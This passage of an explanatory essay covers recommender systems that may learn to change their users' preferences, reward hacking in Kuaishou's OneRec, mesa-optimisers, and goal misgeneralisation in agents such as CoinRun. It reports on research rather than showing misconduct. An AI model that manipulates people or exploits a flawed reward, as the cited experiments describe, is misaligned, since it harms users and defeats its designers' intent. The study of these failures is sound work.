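To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive it could detect. In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, $A$ and $B$, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. The variance of $A$ is always 1. The variance of $B$ is normally $\sigma^2$, but it drops to zero if the learner's last prediction for $A$ was above 0.5.

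If the learner predicts $c$ for $A$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-c)^2] = 1 + c^2$$

A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the loss at the current step and removes $\sigma^2$ from the loss on $B$ at the next. Cheating lowers the average loss whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2 per step, while one that keeps predicting just above 0.5 has an average loss of about 1.25.

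Plain gradient descent passed this test. The gradient of the current loss pushes $c$ back towards zero, and it has no term linking a prediction to the smaller loss it causes at the next step.

Population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners in parallel by gradient descent (the inner loop) and, after each interval, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth (the outer loop). If one learner drifts above 0.5 by chance, it soon has a lower loss than those that did not, so the outer loop copies it, regardless of why its loss fell. This can happen even if no learner is a mesa-optimiser with a goal of its own. Krueger and colleagues expected and found more failures with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that drifts above 0.5, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

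### Playing against one's past self

Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more than cooperating on the current turn, but lowers its reward on the next turn by a whole point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages zero, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But the researchers set the agents to maximise only the current reward, so defection is the intended behaviour. If an agent cooperates, it is responding to an incentive it was supposed to ignore.

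Plain training passed again, and population-based training with large populations often failed. When the researchers replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. This fits the explanation that the outer loop counts consequences that the inner loop ignores. But copying produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that copying also exploited a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so tends to have a higher reward.

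They checked this with Q-learning, which here keeps an average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. It had no outer loop and gave no weight to the future. In three of the five runs in the paper's main figure, the agent still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Cooperation can last because of the payoffs in the table. An agent that defects after cooperating earns 0.5, so defection looks better and the agent repeats it. Each repeat earns −0.5, which lowers the average for defection again.

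Three in five overstates how often this happens. Ten runs failed out of the full set of 30, which includes those five. All of them began from a state with one invented memory of defection and a cooperative first move. Without that starting state, the agent always learned to defect. The result is good evidence that a supposedly short-sighted method can behave otherwise, but a poor guide to how often that would happen.

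A remedy called context swapping worked well in both tests. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so if a learner gives something up now, the next learner gets the benefit. Undesired behaviour fell to nearly the level of plain training, although agents in populations of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program draws a user at random, with more loyal types more likely to be drawn. A small neural network picks the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The loyalty of that user's type then changes in proportion to the type's interest in the top article. The type's interest in that article's topic also rises a little every time, to imitate the illusory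 truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable when they have seen it before.

These rules alone can transform the audience. Suppose one type has an interest of 0.5 in the articles it is shown. At the simulation's rate of change, 0.03, each visit adds 0.015 to its loyalty, so 200 visits add 3. The chance of drawing a type is proportional to $e$ raised to its loyalty, so this type becomes about 20 times as likely to appear as before, relative to the others. If the other nine types' loyalties did not change, its share of visits would rise from 10% to 69%. In the simulation, a single type typically took over within a few hundred steps.

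The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without copying. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the audience's make-up and interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, copying was associated with less shift than plain training, which suggests that a learner must predict fairly well to benefit from the incentive. The pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the audience's make-up changed faster than its interests.

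Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. All the copies of the feed start with the same users, but users in different copies diverge, so when a learner is moved to another copy, its predictions no longer fit the users there. A platform that rotated candidate rankers among groups of users could have the same problem.

### Launch decisions as an outer loop

A/B testing broadly resembles population-based training, because engineers compare several candidate rankers and keep the one that scores best on their metric. A candidate that changes its users continues to serve them until the test ends, so any gain from the change counts in its favour.

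Suppose a team tests two candidate models. The first predicts clicks better than the current model and raises time spent by 0.3% from the first day. The second predicts no better than the current model but gradually turns casual viewers into habitual ones, so it doesn't raise time spent in the first week, then raises it by 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% in the next three. The team would choose the first model after a one-week test, but the second if it compared time spent in the fourth week. The metric wouldn't show whether the model had changed people's habits or people had discovered that the app was worth more of their time.

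Company tests differ in important ways. A company usually compares a few candidates that engineers designed and can inspect, rather than a thousand learners. After a launch, everyone gets the winner, and the next test divides all users at random, so earlier changes in users affect all the new candidates equally. This is rather like context swapping between tests, so the selection pressure comes mostly from changes within a single test.

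Automation could bring the two closer. Instagram's automatic search over ranking weights is already an outer loop. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which Krueger and colleagues consider weaker than population-based training because it adjusts a model's settings and not its learned parameters. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents a system that proposes strategies for A/B tests of industrial recommenders. Its proposals scored 21.2% higher in offline evaluation than those of the best single language model. If such systems let companies run many more tests, faster, launch decisions would look more like the setups with large populations and short intervals, which produced the most failures.

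For now this is an analogy. Krueger and colleagues tested training algorithms in toy environments. Neither their results nor those of *A/B Agent* show that any company's launch decisions have favoured a ranker because it changed people's tastes.

Companies have good reasons to want longer tests. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), a study of push notifications, compared five messages and found that judging them by their results after one day would have promoted some that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. The obvious response is to optimise for the longer period, but that also gives the system more time to raise its score by changing its users.

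### Training for long-run reward

Reinforcement learning can build the longer period into training itself. The software trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximise reward. In a feed, the action is what to show, and the reward may be a click or a minute of viewing. A common objective is the discounted total

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Short-sighted, or myopic, training sets $\gamma$ to zero.

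Suppose the feed can show Juan one of two posts. The first suits his present tastes and leaves him with a 10% chance of clicking on it and on every later post. The second has only an 8% chance of a click, but it changes his tastes so that he clicks on 12% of later posts. Myopic training favors the first. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the first is worth 1.00 discounted expected clicks and the second 0.08 + 1.08 = 1.16, so long-run training favors the second. The two are equal at $\gamma = 0.5$. These values are the same whether the second post introduces Juan to a hobby he loves or to a feud he will regret.

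Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated this problem and proposed a fix in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. Simulated users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Users also adjusted their preferences towards what they had come to expect from the feed, a rule taken from an economic theory in which people choose their preferences.

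The policy trained for long-run engagement drove users far from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. The myopic policy did the same to a much lesser degree. Myopic training removes the reward for changing users, but a feed trained this way can still change them.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that engineers estimate these effects before launching a ranker. A platform cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers train a neural network on logs of what people saw and chose. The network learns to estimate a user's preferences at the moment of each choice and to predict the choice from that estimate. Engineers can then simulate how a group's preferences would change under a ranker that no one has used yet.

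The harder problem is to say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues compare the preferences a policy produces with two reference points, the users' initial preferences and those they would have developed with a feed of random posts. They take the items that users chose under the policy and ask how well the same items would have suited each reference. The penalised objective adds both answers to ordinary engagement:

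$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0,\pi) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}},\pi)\,\right]$$

Here $u_t^{\pi}$ is the preferences under the policy, $u_0$ the initial preferences, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ the preferences under the random feed. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, which were equal in the experiments, set how strongly each comparison counts. The table gives the scores for policies that the researchers trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

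| Policy | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-run policy got the most engagement, but from items that its users would not, on balance, have liked at the start. Adding the penalty led the policy to choose items that they would, on balance, have liked, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though few product teams would agree.

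The method also worked when the researchers used the learned model of users instead of the true rules. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised policy's combined score, giving 8.91 when the true score was 6.33, but it still ranked the penalised policy higher.

A random feed is an odd standard for how preferences develop naturally, since nobody would choose to read one. The penalty can also apply to changes that people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera or giving up a prejudice after reading a good argument. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless policies. Krueger and colleagues prefer to hide the incentive where possible, because a system with no incentive to change people's preferences differs from one with an incentive to keep them fixed.

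### Facebook's forecast of future posts

Facebook's live feed includes a form of long-run optimisation aimed at the people who post. In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that only some producers post more when they receive engagement. Suppose viewers get a value of 0.6 from one producer's post and 0.4 from another's, but only the second will post again, and only if someone engages now. If value in the next period counts for 0.8 as much as value today, showing the second producer's post yields 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. This is more than 0.6, so it is worth giving viewers a slightly worse post today.

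To find out which producers respond to wider distribution, Facebook randomly chose 2% of producers and showed their posts to more of their followers. Those producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a comparison group, and posted 0.19% more. The engineers then trained decision trees to predict which producers would respond most. When they split producers by one of the model's most important inputs, posting rose by about 1.5% (±1.1 points) in the more responsive group and 0.11% (±0.17 points) in the other.

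This ranking is meant to change which posts will be available to rank, so its auto-induced distributional shift is deliberate. It does not reward changes in viewers' tastes. The model predicts how much producers will post, and Lada and colleagues leave the quality of those posts to possible extensions. Without such an extension, the ranking would favor a producer who responds to likes by posting more clickbait.

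### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

YouTube has used a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE to choose recommendations. The training data came partly from other systems and over-represented the items those systems preferred, so engineers had to correct for this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of the correction in which one item has a reward of 10, another 9, and the rest 1. The standard correction puts almost all the probability on the best item, while a version designed for showing two items at once keeps roughly 60% on the best and 40% on the second-best.

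In live tests, these changes raised or lowered watch time by less than 1%. Engineers tested each component against a control that already contained the previous improvements, so the effects cannot simply be added up. The plot of the live effect covers five days, which is long enough to show whether people watched more but much too short to show whether their tastes had changed permanently.

### Reward hacking at Kuaishou

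A recommender can be trained with reinforcement learning without being rewarded for its long-term effects on users, as Kuaishou's reports on OneRec show. To train the first version, engineers had it generate 512 videos for each of a random 1% of users. A separate reward model scored every video, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. Each score covered a single video, so the model got no extra reward if that video changed what the user would watch next month.

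OneRec, Kuaishou's recommendation model, can exploit its reward model. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted, for example by finding items that the reward model overrates. In one comparison, letting OneRec learn from its own latest outputs raised the predicted chance of a view by 5.6%, but its gain in time spent on the app over Kuaishou's older system barely changed, from 1.51% to 1.56%. The engineers attributed this to a poorly defined reward and called it "slight reward hacking".

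OneRec's engineers used the predicted chance of a view as the only reward in these experiments, to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. When OneRec generated 32 candidates per request, training on this reward raised its gain in watch time from 1.62% to 3.17%, but the drop in the number of videos viewed grew from 4.18% to 9.87%. With 512 candidates, the same training made the drop in views slightly smaller. When the engineers switched to a score that combined several kinds of engagement, watch time and views both rose a little.

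OneRec is a more clear-cut case. It names a video by generating a short sequence of code numbers, and many possible sequences match no video. After reinforcement learning, more than half of its outputs were invalid. The engineers added a reward for valid codes, at first applying it to the five most probable outputs out of 128. Those five soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell again. When the engineers instead applied the reward to five outputs picked at random, so that any output could be rewarded, overall validity reached 95%.

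Unless engineers filtered the results, OneRec also showed people more videos from viral content farms, which are accounts that mostly post clipped and reused material of uneven quality. Engineers cut the exposure of these videos by 9.59%, without hurting watch time, by reducing the reward for them once they exceeded a set share. They added this term to the reward formula only after they had noticed the problem.

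The second OneRec learned from what users actually did. To correct for video length, the system ranks each viewing time against the same person's viewing times for similar videos. The top quarter count as successes, videos that drew a "dislike" count as failures, and training ignores the rest. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, this method avoids reward hacking. It removes the errors of a model that predicts what people will do, but it still assumes that long viewing is good for them, and if the feed changes how people watch, that change affects the reward. Comparing people with their own past limits this effect, because someone who starts watching everything for longer soon raises the standard for success.

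Each reward mostly improved what it measured. On the main app, the version trained on the reward model's combined score raised comments by 15.5% and time on the app by 0.27%, compared with the first OneRec. The version trained on actual viewing raised comments by 0.9% and time by 0.30%. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) similarly reports that different rewards led to distinct behaviour on Kuaishou's live-streaming service.

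When the second OneRec handled every request from a test group, comments rose by 29% and likes by 15% on the main app, but views of cold-start videos, which have little or no track record, fell by 44.7%. Those views fell by 36.7% on the lighter version of the app. This recreates the loop that kept Juan from seeing gardening posts.

Other researchers have also found that higher rewards don't always mean better results. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) reports that, on old Amazon shopping data, two learned rewards diverged from recommendation quality, while a fixed, rule-based reward tracked it well. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a method that improved some offline reward scores produced no significant gain in a live test. A revised version, which limited updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable,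 raised the main engagement measures by 0.27% to 0.43%. The two tests ran in different weeks, so comparing the versions with each other is less reliable than comparing each with its own control group.

All these failures involve errors or gaps in the reward, and none shows that a recommender scored better by changing its users. Whether recommenders do this could become a more pressing question if companies train them directly for long-term outcomes. Kuaishou's engineers say that they currently use hand-made rules to link short-term viewing to long-term value, and that they want the model to optimise long-term value directly, though they would still have to define it. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several later behaviours because its engineers think no single signal captures long-term value.

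### How strong is the evidence about real users?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of Carroll's co-authors, has argued that algorithms built to maximise clicks already push people towards more extreme politics, because extreme users are more predictable. But their paper states that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

There is reasonable evidence that what people see can change them. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which a single exposure to a false news story made it seem more accurate later. Carroll and colleagues cite studies of effects on mood, beliefs and preferences. Russell's claim also requires that a ranker promote certain posts *because* changing people improves its score. So far the support for this comes from simulations, and their designers built in the changes in users that raise the ranker's score.

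| Simulation | How users change, by design | Why changing them pays |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Interest in a topic rises whenever it takes the top place, and loyalty follows interest | Accuracy improves as the audience becomes more uniform |
| Carroll and colleagues | Users move towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy | People choose less randomly in some regions |
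| Evans and Kasirzadeh | Exposure to opposing political views polarises people | Changed preferences bring more reward later |

In his thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) describes work by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences. He goes further by giving simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. He writes that he does not mean to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current methods make it possible. Carroll and colleagues likewise chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ.

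The simulations still have some value despite these assumptions. If population-based training had passed every test even where cheating was easy, there would be less reason to worry about harder cases. But we can't use the simulations to estimate how much a model would gain by changing a real person, compared with showing that person something they already like. The gain from showing people what they like is usually immediate and easy to find, while the gain from changing them may take weeks to appear, after thousands of other posts, conversations and events have also influenced them.

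Suppose showing people a certain kind of post raises their later click rate on football posts from 5.0% to 5.1%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference that small takes about 750,000 later impressions in each of two groups, and more if many come from the same people. No single user's history could reveal the effect, but a whole platform would have plenty of data. OneRec's initial training alone processed about 18 billion samples a day. Connecting a click in March with a post shown in January is harder. Training a model on immediate rewards doesn't reinforce that connection, but training it directly on retention or months of engagement would.

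## Whether a ranking model can have a goal of its own

A model trained on months of engagement might learn to choose posts for their effect on what people do later. People often say that such a model wants users to come back, which may be a figure of speech, like saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. But some researchers argue that training can give a model a goal in a more literal sense, and that this goal could differ from the one its designers trained it for.

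### A search inside the model

The best-known statement of the idea is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Good results alone cannot show that a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on the algorithm the system runs. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any algorithm. Its designer did the searching, by considering different ways to seal a bottle.

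Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and the loss or reward the base objective. This search might sometimes produce a network that runs a search of its own, which is called a mesa-optimiser. The standard that network uses to compare options is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to work well during training.

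Suppose a program learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and every door in training is red. A mesa-optimiser whose objective is to reach red things would score perfectly. In a new maze with blue doors, it might plan an efficient route to a red chair. Hubinger and colleagues call this mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective an inner alignment problem. The points Facebook gave for comments were an outer alignment problem, a mismatch between the base objective and what people intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have a badly specified goal and also generalise it badly.

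Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one in the trivial sense that it behaves like a bottle cap. A system has a mesa-objective only if it uses an objective to choose what it does.

### What would favour a mesa-optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce a mesa-optimiser when situations vary too much for fixed rules of thumb to work. Tic-tac-toe does not need one, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that, so strong programs look ahead through possible moves.

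They illustrate the argument with a simple model. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Training has a total effort of $P$, and it costs $f(x)$ of that effort to build a model that can do an amount $x$ of searching when it runs. Training has to spread its remaining effort across all $N$ situations, while the model can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The effort applied to each situation is therefore

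$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If $P$ is 100 and each unit of search uses up 10 units of training, the model can do at most 10 units of search. With five kinds of situation, a model that never searches gets 20 units of effort for each, and one that searches as much as possible gets 10. With 50 kinds, the figures are 2 and 10, so search is the better choice. Hubinger and colleagues say that this toy model rests on many questionable assumptions.

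"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes conditions expected to favour search, and a feed has some of them. Users and posts vary enormously, and a ranker's job is to predict people, which might require it to imitate how they weigh up their options. But a ranker has to score hundreds of posts while someone waits for the app to load, which favours rules of thumb learned during training. Gradient descent also improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that lowers the loss only once most of its parts are in place.

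Most feeds also do much of their searching outside the network, using ordinary software that sorts posts by the network's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that designers might make mesa-optimisers less likely with a roughly similar design, in which they write the search procedure themselves and the network supplies only the objective. A search learned inside the network is less useful if the system already has one.

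### The coin at the end of the level

A model can appear to pursue the wrong goal without running any internal search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In this kind of failure, an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but appears to optimise something other than the reward it was trained on, so it gets a low reward.

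Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

After training the agent, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agent still went skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. It often picked up the coin because it was in the way, so the researchers compared the agent with a policy that couldn't see the coin. The agent missed the coin less often than that policy, which suggests the coin may have had some influence. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels,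 against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even this small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the tests. Nothing in the original levels had distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", just as a feed's log may contain nothing to distinguish two inputs that always coincide.

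The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of each level rather than to go right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The critic and the part that chose moves had therefore learned different proxies, so it is unclear which proxy should count as the agent's goal.

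In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Langosco and colleagues trained them with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was a good proxy for earning rewards. With the ratio reversed, half of the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates mesa-optimisation nor depends on it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, go further and define the problem entirely by behaviour. In their definition, a model must be able to do the intended task under the new conditions, perhaps after a little more tuning, but behave as if it were doing a different one. It does not need an internal representation of a goal.

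In some of their examples, the agent itself causes the change. In one simulation, an agent is rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent is bad at chopping, getting better at it always increases its reward, so its experience doesn't distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. Once it becomes skilled, it clears nearly all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently. Similarly, a ranker could learn to promote whatever gets the most comments while quarrels are rare, then fill the feed with quarrels until people leave.

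By this definition, some shortcuts might count as goal misgeneralisation. A ranker that relied on the local newspapers' blue banner would still find blue banners reliably after a gossip site copied them, and a little retraining might restore its ability to find posts people value. It would then meet most of the conditions, provided that putting blue banners first counts as a task, but few people would say it had acquired a goal.

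### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers have since found something closer to a mesa-optimiser in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no rules for predicting the effects of moves and no search procedure.

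*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers could read the agent's planned moves from the network's internal activity and change them. Edits to the agent's plan for its own moves in the network's third layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for edits in random directions. Edits to its plan for the boxes succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

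*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the algorithm. Some of the network's channels act as maps of the board, and high activity at a square means a box there will later move in a particular direction. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones. When the researchers repeatedly cleared the stored activity of the 59 channels that hold routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

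Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. The evidence for an internal search is strong, and they found similar mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately. The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the strength of a route in the network does not reflect its length. The network tends to take short routes only because they reach the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

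Sokoban also has exact rules, so the same push always has the same effect, whereas people respond differently to the same post in a feed and the effects may take weeks to appear. The Sokoban network shows that reward training can produce planning, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is in a recommender. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

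Language models offer another kind of evidence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of two to four small programming tasks and looked for a representation of the task it was about to start. They found it in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier text. Using the outputs from three tokens (fragments of text) before a task began, they could produce a correct description of the task about 90% of the time. When they copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same task with different code.

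The model did not carry this representation forward as it wrote. It seems to reread the instructions often, compare them with the code so far, and work out what remains. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. Another language model judged these results, with some human checks. Models of this size did not reliably keep to a task when the researchers put obstacles in the way. This is a serious limitation if a goal is something a system pursues by whatever means are available.

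*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of a language-model agent's behaviour with attempts to read its internal representations. The agent moved through a grid towards a target, and its network held a rough map of the agent's position and the target's. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The paper argues that behavioural tests alone are not enough to establish what an agent is pursuing.

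### Learning from the context

Sequence-based rankers, like language models, can adapt to examples in their input without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and some researchers think it involves a small optimiser inside the network.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one simplified attention layer can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent on a prediction problem. Suppose the context holds $N$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input $x$. If the model being fitted is a straight line through zero that starts with a slope of zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives the prediction

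$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i\, x$$

An attention layer can compute this directly, because it compares the new input with each earlier one (the product $x_i x$) and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by these products.

For example, suppose Juan watched a post with a football rating of 1 for two seconds and one with a rating of 2 for four seconds. The next post has a rating of 3. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction is three seconds after one step and 4.5 after two. Further steps bring it closer to six seconds, which fits the pattern exactly, and the network's permanent parameters stay the same throughout.

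When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on simple regression problems, training found parameters that matched their construction. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best possible parameters for a simplified transformer on these problems carry out one step of a refined version of gradient descent. In a follow-up, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They again found a process like gradient descent, and called it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective was the error of a small temporary model on the part of the sequence already seen:

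$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

Here $s_{t'}$ is an item in the sequence, and $\Phi$ is the set of numbers the temporary model uses to predict the next item.

It is much less certain that large models trained on ordinary text do the same. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the mathematical construction needs some parameter tables in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero, while the tables in the language model LLaMa have far fewer zeros. Ordinary gradient descent on a batch of examples also gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, but in-context learning is sensitive to their order. In their experiments with LLaMa, the two methods changed the model's outputs differently. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

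According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), some researchers explain in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, while others trace it to attention heads that find and continue earlier patterns. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger language models depend mainly on "function-vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task.

Even if a feed ranker does run gradient descent on Juan's history, it would have only a very limited kind of goal. It would search for the settings of a temporary model that best fit what Juan has already done. His past actions are fixed, so showing him different posts tomorrow can't reduce the error on them. The search ends when the network produces its predictions. A mesa-optimiser that tried to make Juan more predictable would also need to represent his future behaviour, compare how different posts would affect it, and have some influence over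 which post he saw. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that solving regression problems in context is not agentic behaviour.

### Four systems and one change

The differences are easier to see if the same change happens to several systems. Suppose people in one country grow tired of quarrels. They still click on them, but are then less likely to open the app the next day.

| System | Does it search over options? | Does it represent an outcome? | Would it keep pursuing that outcome after the change? |
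|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor | No. Other software sorts the posts | Only the chance of a click | No. It keeps making predictions |
| Sequence-based ranker | Possibly over ways to fit a person's history | Predicted actions, such as a reply | Probably not, though its predictions adapt |
| Long-horizon reinforcement learner | Possibly over what to show | Often an estimate of later reward | Unclear. It may pursue a proxy |
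| Platform, with its engineers and launch metrics | Yes, over models and weights | Yes, in metrics and people's plans | Often, unless people change the aim |

The click predictor takes one post and outputs the probability of a click. It predicts clicks as a weather forecast predicts rain, and neither prediction is an attempt to cause the event. After the change, its predictions are still correct, so quarrels stay at the top of the feed while the audience shrinks.

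Frequent retraining makes the feed more adaptable. If people stop clicking on quarrels, the retrained model predicts fewer clicks for them and the software moves other posts up. Together, the predictor, the log, the training process and the sort keep finding whatever draws clicks, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm. But the system does not respond when people stop visiting, because they no longer produce impressions to learn from.

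A sequence-based ranker can adapt to a user without being retrained. If Juan has started to skip quarrels, his recent history may lower the predicted chance that he will click on the next one. This makes the prediction more accurate, but it is not an attempt to keep him on the app. X's ranker scores each candidate post separately, so it can't compare two of them. This reasoning would not apply to a similar ranker trained to choose whole lists of posts for their long-term effects.

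For the reinforcement learner, the answer depends on what it learned in training. Suppose it was rewarded for return visits at a time when quarrels brought people back. It may have learned simply to show quarrels, as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Or it may have learned to estimate how each post affects the chance of a return visit and choose posts accordingly. Both policies would behave the same until people grew tired of quarrels, when the second could switch to other posts if it detected the change. YouTube's published tests of reinforcement learning measured watch time, which can't show which kind of policy the system had learned.

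The platform most clearly passes all three parts of the test. Its staff compare models, tune weights and watch daily use, so they would probably notice the falling visits and respond, as Facebook did when comments fell in 2017. They can also decide to pursue a different goal, as Facebook later did with political posts. But a platform is made up of many people, so its safety staff and growth staff may want different things, and the launch metric may not reflect either group's view of what is good for users.

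### Two accounts of a goal

Philosophers disagree about whether a system's behaviour is enough to show that it has a goal. On the view associated with Daniel Dennett, it makes sense to say that a system has a goal if this helps to explain and predict what it does. On Jerry Fodor's view, the system must represent the goal explicitly, and that representation must help cause its behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues turn the behavioural view into a calculation. For a record of behaviour $\tau$, they ask how probable it would be if the system were an agent pursuing one of many possible rewards $R$:

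$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

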